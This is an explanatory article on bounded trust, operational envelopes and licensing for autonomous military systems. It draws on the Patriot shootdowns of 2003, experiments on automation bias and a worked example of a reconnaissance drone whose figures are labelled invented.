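# Bounded trust in human-machine teams: operational limits for autonomous military systems and the licences that state them

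## What it means to trust an autonomous system within limits

Bounded trust is an approach to using autonomous machines, mainly in armed forces. People rely on a machine only for stated tasks, in stated conditions and with stated powers to act, and only as far as they have evidence that it behaves dependably within those limits. The approach responds to the difficulty that a commander who sends out an autonomous system answers for what it does but cannot watch each of its actions or fully predict them.

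### Autonomous systems and human-machine teams

An autonomous system is a machine that is given a goal and then chooses its own actions for some period without step-by-step human instruction. A drone is autonomous when its operator names a place to photograph and leaves the route to the software, but not when a pilot steers it by radio.

Official definitions differ on whether an autonomous system must use artificial intelligence (AI). *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), requires it to contain AI-based components. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not require AI. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy*, 2024).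 The Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, meet the US definition although their designs date from the 1970s and use no AI. Sailors switch them on and set limits on a target's speed and angle of approach, and the guns then select and engage targets within those limits.

The American wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021), a British review from TAS Hub, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. This is probably the most useful way to look at it, since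 the label matters less to a commander than which decisions people have left to the machine.

A human-machine team is one or more people and machines that share a task, with one person answerable for the result. The engineer Gillespie (2022), in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, bases the need for a single answerable person on the law. Courts and inquiries presume that people are ultimately responsible for what automated systems do, so every decision and action of the team must be traceable to an identifiable person or post-holder. Here, the commander is the person who decides to use the system for a mission and answers for that decision. This definition simplifies real practice, where hundreds of people may spend months choosing targets, as Schraagen points out.

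### Why a commander cannot supervise each action

In the simplest kind of team that Gillespie describes, a person hands tasks to equipment whose responses follow fixed rules. Testing and built-in mechanical or software limits keep the equipment safe. The user knows what it will do next and does any adapting. This arrangement stops working once tasks have to move between people and machines faster than a person can assign them. Software, rather than the person in charge, then decides which machine does what at a given moment. If the software also learns from data, its choices may change in ways that nobody specified beforehand. The philosopher Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, thinks some of this is unavoidable, because a system that adapts to its surroundings using incomplete information will rarely be wholly predictable.

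Armed forces also want such machines for the jobs that are hardest to supervise. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) list such jobs in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US non-profit research organisation. The jobs involve dangerous places, very short response times, long endurance, tedious work or poor communications. For example, a ship's gun has seconds to react to a missile, and an underwater vehicle may have no link to anyone who could approve its next move.

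American doctrine now allows for greater autonomy. The Pentagon approved new targeting principles in April 2026 but did not publish them. Bloomberg reporters who saw the text found a statement that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", as NDTV reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice, while the statement in the doctrine is about future warfare.

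On slower missions a person could still approve every action, but Schraagen, drawing on work by the engineer Mary Cummings, doubts that this always adds control. An operator who must make life-and-death decisions under time pressure, with far too much information coming in, is more likely to make a mistake than the people who planned the attack in advance.

The commander therefore needs a different kind of assurance for an autonomous system than for ordinary equipment. Tate and colleagues write that with such equipment, it is enough to know that the machine will carry out commands faithfully. An autonomous system must also "dependably command itself" by choosing suitable actions in time, while the people and other machines around it also adapt.

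### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to depend on a system whose actions one cannot fully monitor or control. A commander who could see and correct everything the system did would not need to trust it. The definition Gillespie adopts adds that the trusting party accepts being vulnerable because they expect the other party to do a particular thing that matters.

A system's trustworthiness is the demonstrated likelihood that it behaves as designed under stated conditions. A crew's trust may not match the system's trustworthiness. They may rely on an untrustworthy machine or switch off one that works.

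Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a later IDA paper, breaks trustworthiness into three requirements:

1. When people use the system correctly, it dependably does its job well.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are meant to work with it dependably do use it correctly.

The last requirement is easy to forget. A self-driving car fails it, however good its software, if the driver must act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom, because people are bad at monitoring a task they have no part in. Testing the machine alone therefore cannot show whether the team is trustworthy.

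A trustworthy system may be unusable if nobody can show that it is trustworthy. Tate compares AI today with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would hold. He calls a system "assured" when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. He objects to the common phrase "building in trust" because designers can work on the machine, but trust depends on what other people learn about it. An operator has to learn when to rely on the system, while the commander and the officials who buy it need an explicit argument supported by evidence.

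### Why "do you trust this system?" is incomplete

Wood explains that philosophers commonly analyse trust as a three-part relation between someone who trusts, someone or something trusted, and an action that the first expects of the second. The question "Do you trust this system?" leaves out the action. *Trusted Partners*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes it by tying trust to the system's ability to accomplish "defined tasks and goals".

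The short question also combines several qualities. Wood relies here on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words related to trust. The words fell into four groups (reliable, capable, sincere, ethical), which formed two larger ones, trust in performance and moral trust. A weapon can merit one kind of trust without the other. A targeting system might find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them every time, but take no account of civilians standing nearby. Another might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. A single scale of trustworthiness is therefore a poor way to compare them.

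Whether to trust an autonomous system also depends on the mission. Wood imagines the same highly lethal attack drone used by a peacekeeping force, which would have good reason not to trust it, and by an army at war with an equal, which might trust it a great deal.

Test conditions also matter when deciding whether to trust a system. Schraagen describes a coalition commander who must decide during a conflict whether to use an AI system from an allied country. Experts tell the commander that the developers tested it thoroughly. That answer, though true, is nearly useless if the test conditions were unlike those of the conflict. Even a slightly different camera angle can make an AI system behave differently from how it did in training.

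Trust also depends on which actions the system may take. A commander may be happy for a machine to find and report vehicles but unwilling to let it fire on them, even though the same cameras and software find the vehicles in both cases. Gillespie proposes that a machine refer an action to the person in charge when the action's effect is in doubt or when it would exceed a limit fixed in advance, much as a junior member of a human team checks with the leader. Such an authority limit makes the machine easier to trust because the commander has to trust it with less.

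### Bounded trust and bounded autonomy

Bounded trust is trust that extends only to stated tasks, conditions and actions for which there is evidence. This is a working definition, since the phrase has no settled one and the nearest established uses of "bounded" apply it to the machine. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) concludes that the most credible deployments in every field it covers, from power grids to uncrewed aircraft, are "bounded-autonomy systems". In the essay *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026), "bounded agentic systems" may plan, delegate and act only within preset limits on their tools, their view of the data and their stopping conditions.

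Schraagen gives the fullest account of bounded autonomy in a military setting. He models it on the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people cannot reason through all of a complex problem, so they act sensibly within a simplified model of it. Schraagen sees machines as being in a similar position. He starts with a strict test of autonomy from the human-factors researcher David Kaber, which requires a system to keep functioning in its surroundings, need no help from others, and govern itself, including setting its own goals. No current weapon passes this test, and Kaber would call such weapons merely automated. Schraagen instead relaxes the test. A boundedly autonomous system keeps a limited set of functions going for a limited time, depends on settings that people chose while planning the mission, and pursues goals that people gave it.

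Schraagen therefore distinguishes platform autonomy from mission autonomy. Platform autonomy is what the machine does for itself after activation, such as selecting and engaging targets. Mission autonomy covers what the machine should do and within which constraints, and despite its name it stays with people. The Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and dives into any radar that matches its criteria, has platform autonomy. People control it by choosing the area and the criteria before launch. Schraagen argues that the autonomy of such a machine is controllable only when the commander gives it orders as tasks, conditions and constraints.

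The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that control before activation hardly shows that control is unnecessary afterwards. Schraagen replies in the same chapter that a weapon that departs from its constraints cannot have been properly tested, and that commanders would not accept such a weapon. His reply relies heavily on testing, and his own story of the coalition commander suggests that testing will not always be enough.

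Here, bounded trust requires more than bounded autonomy. A programmer can in an afternoon confine a drone to one valley, but the commander has no reason to rely on it there until somebody has found out whether it behaves well inside the valley.

Some writers doubt that bounded trust is enough for war. Heather Roff and David Danks, in a 2018 paper summarised in *Principles into Practice*, distinguish trust based on predictable behaviour from interpersonal trust, which rests on understanding the other's values and dispositions. They argue that predictability may be enough for simple tools, but that war is too changeable for it. Wood likewise holds that trust in war cannot be reduced to lists of dos and don'ts, and he wants soldiers to learn to work with such systems as handlers work with dogs. The strength of the objection depends on the task. Predictability provides much of the trust needed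 for a reconnaissance flight over known ground, but much less of what is needed for deciding whom to attack in a crowded town. A commander who takes bounded trust seriously may have to conclude that nobody can yet state adequate limits for the latter task.

### The envelope, the aircraft and the licence

Pilots already rely on machines within limits. An aircraft's flight envelope is the combinations of speed, altitude and load at which it can fly safely. If it flies too slowly the wing stalls, and if it flies too fast the structure may fail. The stalling speed rises in a tight turn, so no single minimum speed is right for every manoeuvre. Engineers and test pilots have already established these limits, so the pilot does not need to work them out in the air.

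An operational envelope applies the same idea to a whole system and its use. It is the set of tasks, conditions and actions within which people may use the system. Civil standards for automated road vehicles call the part about conditions the operational design domain. The edges of an operational envelope are harder to find than those of a flight envelope, because engineers can calculate much of a flight envelope from well-understood physics but have no comparable theory of when image-recognition software will fail.

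The running example is an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, adapted from the 2016 IDA paper by Tate and colleagues. An operator gives it a target of interest, and it plans its own route there. All numbers given for it are invented.

The aircraft's main dangers are wind and tall obstacles, which are worse together. Strong wind pushes the aircraft off its planned path and makes its estimates of airspeed and ground speed less accurate. If the ground speed estimate is wrong by 2 metres per second and nothing corrects it for 20 seconds, the aircraft will be 40 metres from its calculated position. This hardly matters over an empty plain, but it could cause a collision beside a line of utility poles.

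Tate and colleagues suggest that permission to use the aircraft should grow in stages:

| | Flat, open terrain | Trees, buildings or utility poles |
|---|---|---|
| Light wind | First stage | Second stage, separate permission |
| Stronger wind | Second stage, separate permission | Last stage, general operations |

An aircraft may earn both second-stage permissions and still not be allowed to fly among obstacles in a strong wind. The envelope has to cover combinations of conditions, as a flight envelope does, because separate lists of acceptable winds and acceptable terrain would miss the most dangerous case.

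The permission resembles a driving licence, a comparison Tate and colleagues use for their licensing proposal. A driving licence lets its holder drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. Motorcycles and buses need separate licences, and an ordinary licence does not allow the holder to run a limousine service. The authority grants it on evidence such as age, training, a road test and past record, without claiming that the driver will never crash. Similarly, an authority could license a system, often together with its human operators, for a specified set of missions and environments. But an examiner can learn a good deal from a short road test because long experience has shown how people who pass it tend to drive elsewhere. Nobody has that experience with a new autonomous aircraft, so its licence needs much more explicit evidence.

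For the reconnaissance aircraft, the first step is to define the winds and terrain it may operate in and how to measure them. The second is to define its authority. For instance, it may choose its own way round a mast but must get permission before it leaves its assigned area. Testers then gather evidence that the aircraft stays dependable within those limits and present it in a dependability case, which consists of an explicit claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. Because the wind may rise after take-off, a separate component called a run-time monitor checks whether the aircraft is still inside its limits and, if it is not, triggers a fallback action such as turning for home. A licensing authority examines all this and grants or refuses a licence. This raises the problem of disclosure. The authority, and perhaps an ally who wants to use the aircraft, must see enough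 of the evidence to believe it, but the developer has good reason to guard the details, because an enemy who knew the wind limit would know which days were safe for moving in the open.

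## When commanders trust a system too much or too little

A commander who trusts an autonomous system too much will send it on missions it is likely to fail, or stop checking work that still needs checking. One who trusts it too little will leave it unused, or tie up a crew supervising tasks it does well.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews research on how people rely on machines. It describes the goal as calibrated trust, or trust that matches what the machine can do. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The two usually go together, but an operator who trusts an autopilot may not use it if there is no time to switch it on.

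The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too much on its automated navigation system. When the system malfunctioned, they did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of their benefit.

Having the right amount of trust overall is not enough. Trust should also change about as much as capability does, which Lee and See call resolution. It should be specific too, and bounded trust requires both functional and temporal specificity. An operator whose trust is functionally specific might trust a drone to find vehicles but not to tell a tank from a tractor. An operator whose trust is temporally specific trusts the same drone less when fog comes in.

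Lee and See sort the information people need to judge how far to trust a machine into three kinds: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. For instance, a machine's past performance is a poor guide once people use it for something its designers did not intend.

Being suspicious of automation in general cannot replace this information. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but say this needs more research.

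### How an average misleads

Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft completes 99% of its sorties in easy conditions (light wind over open ground) and 70% in hard ones (strong wind among obstacles). If 86% of its sorties are in easy conditions, its overall success rate is

0.86 × 0.99 + 0.14 × 0.70 ≈ 0.95

| Conditions | Sorties out of 100 | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 14 | 4.2 |
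| All | 100 | 5.1 |

A commander who knows only the 95% figure and faces a hard sortie will expect about a one in 20 chance of failure. The real chance is three in ten, about six times as high. The figure is also too pessimistic for an easy sortie, and could lead the commander to keep an unneeded second aircraft in reserve. A single average can therefore cause both over-reliance and under-use in the same unit. The average also depends on the weather. If half the sorties were hard, it would drop to about 85% even if the aircraft had not changed.

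Experience may not correct the mistake. A unit that flies 20 easy sorties has about an 82% chance of seeing no failures (0.99 to the power of 20), and learns nothing about hard conditions. A good run may even make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

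The commander therefore needs the success rates for both easy and hard sorties, and a way to tell which rate applies today. That depends on how somebody has defined "easy" and "hard". A commander with calibrated trust can still order a hard sortie, but should know its chance of success. A 70% chance may be quite acceptable if the aircraft is cheap and the alternative is to send a patrol on foot.

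### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies whatever its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

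*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a personal account by an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot system for over 35 years. Hawley traces the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to misidentify. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which come in too fast for a person to manage each step, and the Army came out of the war with what Hawley considers unwarranted trust in it. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In Lee and See's terms, it was relying on the system's performance in one task and overlooking the system's purpose.

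The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what happened. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew's display showed it coming straight at them. The criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado also met them. Patriot also sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that its own crew could not see.

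The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired, but if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the battery's isolation, the Tornado's faulty transponder and the crew's training. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system,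 and this crew trusted it as much as they had been taught to.

Commanders then tried to add a check by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. Hawley describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant that they should prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the system fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18.

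Investigators disagreed with Hawley about the blame. Ricks (2004) reported in the Washington Post article *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two batteries and a command centre. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. His explanation seems more useful, because a reprimand would not have stopped the next officer from giving the same order with the same intent.

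The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the whole campaign. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The panel found that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a campaign with over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It also blamed the poorly performing electronic identification system and the weak links between air defence units.

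The same record can support very different levels of trust. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a tiny rate, but Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, nearly one in five. A crew deciding whether to fire needs something like the second figure, because they have to judge whether this particular track is really a missile.

Within a few weeks, the military went from relying on Patriot too much to using it too little. After the second shootdown the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade the batteries to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. The restriction was understandable after three airmen had died, but it also covered ballistic missile defence, the one task Patriot had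 done well.

The Defense Science Board recommended more oversight and control by operators, but Hawley is less confident that this works. Patriot crews face the same boredom as the driver of a self-driving car, and a general at the Army's air defence school described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The official requirement for "positive human control" has never had a clear definition, and Hawley has seen it amount to little more than a person sitting at the console. The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, but as of 2017 it had not lengthened their training much.

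### Experiments on advice from machines

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated systems, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress and shot the airliner down.

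In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, drawn from the general public rather than the military. Participants judged whether military aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation, and participants could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested for these conditions or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

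People who knew least about AI switched their answers after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. In Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation, a little knowledge made people overconfident. The advice was sometimes right, so these rates measure how readily people deferred, not how often they were wrong. Calling the algorithm extensively tested made surprisingly little difference, raising switching by less than two percentage points.

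Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The description of the adviser affected the cadets much more. They switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the civilians. The overall switching rates in the paper's tables are about twice those in its text, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

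This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to write down a system's limits, because future officers responded to a short statement about testing. It does not show that the statement improved their decisions, because the researchers chose the description and the correctness of the advice separately, so an adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right.

The cadets did make fewer over-reliance mistakes. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, they switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of cases, against 9.0% for the civilians. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. Training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The civilians took part three years earlier, before most people had used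 a chatbot. They also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. Adjusting for practice scores may not remove the full effect of such a large gap.

Cadets and civilians rejected correct advice from the algorithm at about the same rate, 44% and 45%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that whatever protects cadets from over-reliance does not prevent under-use. But the measure probably overstates aversion. It counts everyone who did not switch, and the number of rounds in the analysis suggests that this includes people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already agreed with the advice.

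Neither experiment told participants where the adviser was likely to fail, which is what a commander would need to know about the reconnaissance aircraft. In a closer test, the adviser would be worse when the picture was obscured, and researchers would tell half the participants so and see whether they relied on it less in those rounds. That information alone may not be enough. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they push people to check the machine's output independently, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A wind limit is probably more useful if the operator has to check it before launch than if it is only written in a manual.

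### Trust, reliance and control

Some people object that it makes no sense to trust a machine. They argue that trusting someone means counting on their goodwill or their promise, and feeling betrayed if they let you down. Because a machine has no goodwill and makes no promises, in their view a commander can control it, or rely on it as on a bridge, but cannot trust it.

In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) find that the standard for trusting a weapon depends on whether one sees it as a tool or a moral agent. Reliability and predictability are enough for a tool, but the standard for a moral agent is higher. Somebody who sees the weapon as a tool can accept nearly everything about calibration and say "reliance" instead of "trust". Trust as defined earlier does not require the machine to have goodwill.

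The objection is correct that some of the trust belongs with people and institutions rather than the machine. Horowitz and Kahn, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, distinguish trust in a particular actor, which comes from knowledge or shared experience, from confidence, which comes from laws, norms and benchmarks. Lee and See similarly note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession. A commander who accepts a licensed aircraft is largely depending on the people who tested and approved it, and those people can break a promise.

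In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, the legal scholar McFarland observes that developers and lawyers have been working towards different goals. Developers want systems that deserve trust, and accept some uncertainty about what those systems will do. Lawyers and diplomats want people to control the systems, and hardly mention trust. Some research on organisations treats trust and control as substitutes, so that a manager who trusts an employee less needs more formal control. Other research treats them as complements that can strengthen each other.

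McFarland proposes that the law should limit what the system does, while interfering no more than necessary in how it stays within those limits. Designers should then make sure that operators never have to trust the system beyond them. For this to work, the law has to state its limits in terms that fit the way people trust machines, which would affect how states review new weapons and assign responsibility. Supporters of human control would concede less than it may seem, because the chair of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons had already accepted, in a 2021 summary that McFarland quotes, that human control need not be direct and manual, and could include boundaries on the weapon and on where people use it.

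The commander would control the reconnaissance aircraft's area, the maximum wind it flies in and its time of return, and trust it to choose the route. Some risk remains because one in 100 easy sorties still fails, and a person or a system has to notice when the wind exceeds the limit.

The Patriot cases are a harder test of stated limits, because Patriot had limits too. The Tornado met the programmed criteria for a missile and the Patriot crew obeyed their rules of engagement, but neither the criteria nor the rules suited the airspace over Kuwait. Before the F/A-18 was lost, commanders had added a sensible limit, but one officer removed it without realising what his order would do. Stated limits therefore satisfy the demand for control only if they rest on evidence from conditions like the current ones, and if the people giving orders know exactly what each limit prevents and what lifts it.

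Someone who thinks that only a moral agent should decide whom to attack will want a limit on the machine's authority that leaves the decision to a human, and will not be satisfied by any limit on wind or area.

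## Specifying the conditions in which a system may operate

A useful operational envelope starts from the ways in which a human-machine team could fail. One way to write it has six steps:

1. List the missions.
2. Work out how the team could fail in each one.
3. Find the conditions that cause each failure.
4. Choose variables that describe those conditions and that somebody can measure.
5. Set a threshold for each variable.
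6. State who or what will observe each variable, and when.

The mission list has to be specific. The reconnaissance aircraft can photograph a bridge from a safe height, but to read the markings on a parked lorry it must fly low among trees and poles. A list that just says "reconnaissance" would cover both tasks, even though they need different limits.

### Working back from failures

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for finding possible failures in human-machine teams. Analysts draw the person's and the machine's work as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point they ask how the exchange could go wrong. The person might use the machine's output in a way the designer never intended. The machine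 might give unacceptable answers too often, change its answer after a tiny change in the input, or perform badly near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. The analysts then trace the causes and effects of each failure.

Larwood and colleagues imagine an AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. An aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, and the controller cannot make sense of the system's recommendation in time. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the system or follow it without understanding it. They suggest two possible causes: data at the edge of the operational envelope, and a sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. An envelope can deal with the unusual data by ruling out the conditions that produce them. The unstable sequence is a design fault, which the developer should fix.

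For the reconnaissance aircraft, one important exchange is the operator's choice of target. The aircraft plans a route to the target from a stored map. If somebody put up a pole after the survey for that map, the aircraft may hit it even though the operator and the software both did what they were supposed to do. The envelope therefore needs a limit on the age of the survey.

### Lists of conditions for road vehicles

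This kind of analysis only finds failures that somebody thinks of, so it helps to have a ready-made list of conditions to check against, and the car industry has written several.

SAE International's standard J3016 defines the levels of driving automation and the term "operational design domain". The domain is the conditions in which designers meant a driving feature to work, including the weather, the place, the time of day and the kinds of road and traffic. Each feature has its own domain, so the same car may have one for driving itself in motorway queues and another for parking. Only features at the highest level of automation have an unrestricted domain.

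ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts the conditions into three groups:

- **Scenery:** things that stay put, such as roads, junctions and buildings.
- **Environmental conditions:** weather, light and communication links.
- **Dynamic elements:** other traffic and the vehicle's own movement.

Each group divides into finer ones until "bad weather" becomes something measurable, such as millimetres of rain per hour.

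This list is useful for the reconnaissance aircraft too. Poles and trees are scenery, and wind is an environmental condition. But nothing said about the aircraft so far covers dynamic elements, such as helicopters and other drones. The simplest remedy is to fly it only in an area closed to other aircraft.

### The envelope of the reconnaissance aircraft

The written envelope might look like this. As before, all the numbers are invented.

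| Variable | Limit | Failure it guards against | How the team observes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Up to 10 m/s | Drifting into an obstacle | Ground reading before launch, aircraft's own estimate in flight |
| Obstacles | Below 10 m | Drifting into an obstacle | Survey map less than 30 days old |
| Area | One named area, closed to other aircraft | Flying over unsurveyed ground or into other traffic | Satellite navigation |
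| Duration | 45 minutes from launch to landing | Running out of power | Onboard clock |
| Software | One named version | Behaviour that testers have not seen | Automatic check at start-up |

Each threshold needs a reason that another engineer could check. For example, the 45-minute limit is based on the battery, which lasts 60 minutes. The far edge of the area is 12 km from the launch point, so at an airspeed of 20 m/s the flight home takes 10 minutes in still air but 20 minutes against a 10 m/s headwind. The limit leaves 15 minutes in reserve, which covers the extra 10 minutes with 5 left over.

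Each threshold also needs an exact definition. Weather services usually report wind as an average over several minutes, and a gust lasting a few seconds can easily be 50% stronger. The aircraft's wind limit therefore applies to gusts at the height where it flies. Without that detail, a crew could read an average of 8 m/s, launch the aircraft in good faith and send it into gusts of 12 m/s.

The software limit is strict because updates usually improve the aircraft but could also make it worse at some tasks. An update that makes it better at recognising vehicles could make it worse at recognising poles, and nobody would know until somebody tested it again.

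### When two conditions combine

The table still contains a mistake. Its wind and obstacle limits are each reasonable, but an aircraft that obeys both could hit a pole.

Suppose that wind makes the aircraft's estimate of its ground speed wrong by a tenth of the wind speed. Suppose also that trees and buildings block satellite signals when the aircraft flies low, so that it goes without a position correction for 2 seconds per metre of obstacle height. The distance it drifts between corrections is the speed error multiplied by the time:

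drift = (0.1 × wind speed) × (2 × obstacle height)

The aircraft plans to stay 15 metres away from every obstacle on its map. Testers try it over low hedges in a strong wind, then near tall obstacles in a light wind. Both trials go well, so the testers set both limits at 10.

| Wind | Obstacle height | Speed error | Time without correction | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2 m | 1.0 m/s | 4 s | 4 m |
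| 2 m/s | 10 m | 0.2 m/s | 20 s | 4 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 1.0 m/s | 20 s | 20 m |

Nobody flew the combination in the last row, where the aircraft drifts further than its 15-metre allowance. The staged permissions described earlier were meant to avoid this danger.

To keep drift to 10 metres, the wind speed multiplied by the obstacle height must not exceed 50. A crew in the field may not want to multiply, so the envelope could instead lower the wind limit to 5 m/s where any obstacle is taller than 5 metres. This removes the dangerous combination of strong wind and tall obstacles, but it also rules out some safe flights. It would forbid a flight with 6-metre obstacles and a wind of 8 m/s, although the aircraft would drift only 9.6 metres.

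The number of combinations to consider grows quickly as variables are added. In *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, Costello (2020) wrote a specification for an uncrewed naval helicopter that has to choose where to land. Under one of its rules, a landing site is unacceptable if either the wind or the elevation is outside its limits. The procedure has eight yes-or-no checks, which give 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes, and Costello listed them all. He also modelled the specification in a theorem prover, a program that checks whether conclusions follow from stated rules. Such a program can find gaps and contradictions in an envelope, but it cannot determine whether a site that only just passes on both wind and elevation is safe unless somebody has written a rule about the two together.

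Engineers cannot test every combination of conditions, so they have to decide which ones matter using their knowledge of how failures happen. In this case, drift equals speed error multiplied by time, so they could have predicted trouble when both were high.

### Conditions designed for, tested in and permitted

The word "envelope" can refer to three different sets of conditions:

- **Designed:** the conditions the developer built the system to handle, which is what "operational design domain" means in SAE J3016.
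- **Tested:** the conditions in which testers have seen how the system behaves.
- **Permitted:** the conditions in which a commander may use it.

The developer might design the reconnaissance aircraft for winds up to 15 m/s, the testers might fly it in winds up to 12 m/s, and the permission might cover only winds up to 10 m/s. The permitted conditions should fall within both the conditions the aircraft was designed for and those it was tested in.

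The conditions in which a system may operate should fall within those in which it has been tested, because a design describes only what the developer intended. For example, a developer may believe that an aircraft can cope with winds of 15 m/s even though nobody has seen it do so.

A system should stay inside the designed set even if it has tested well outside it. Suppose the aircraft flew five successful sorties over snow, although its developer had never trained the software on pictures of snow. Nobody can explain why it worked or say whether it would work in deeper snow or when the sun is low. The results give the developer good reason to look into snow, but they don't give a commander good reason to rely on the aircraft there.

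The permitted set also needs a margin, because instruments have errors and the wind can rise after launch. Larwood and colleagues similarly suggest designing for a "safety margin" around the conditions that users expect. They add that checking whether an operational design domain is right remains very difficult and is an open research question.

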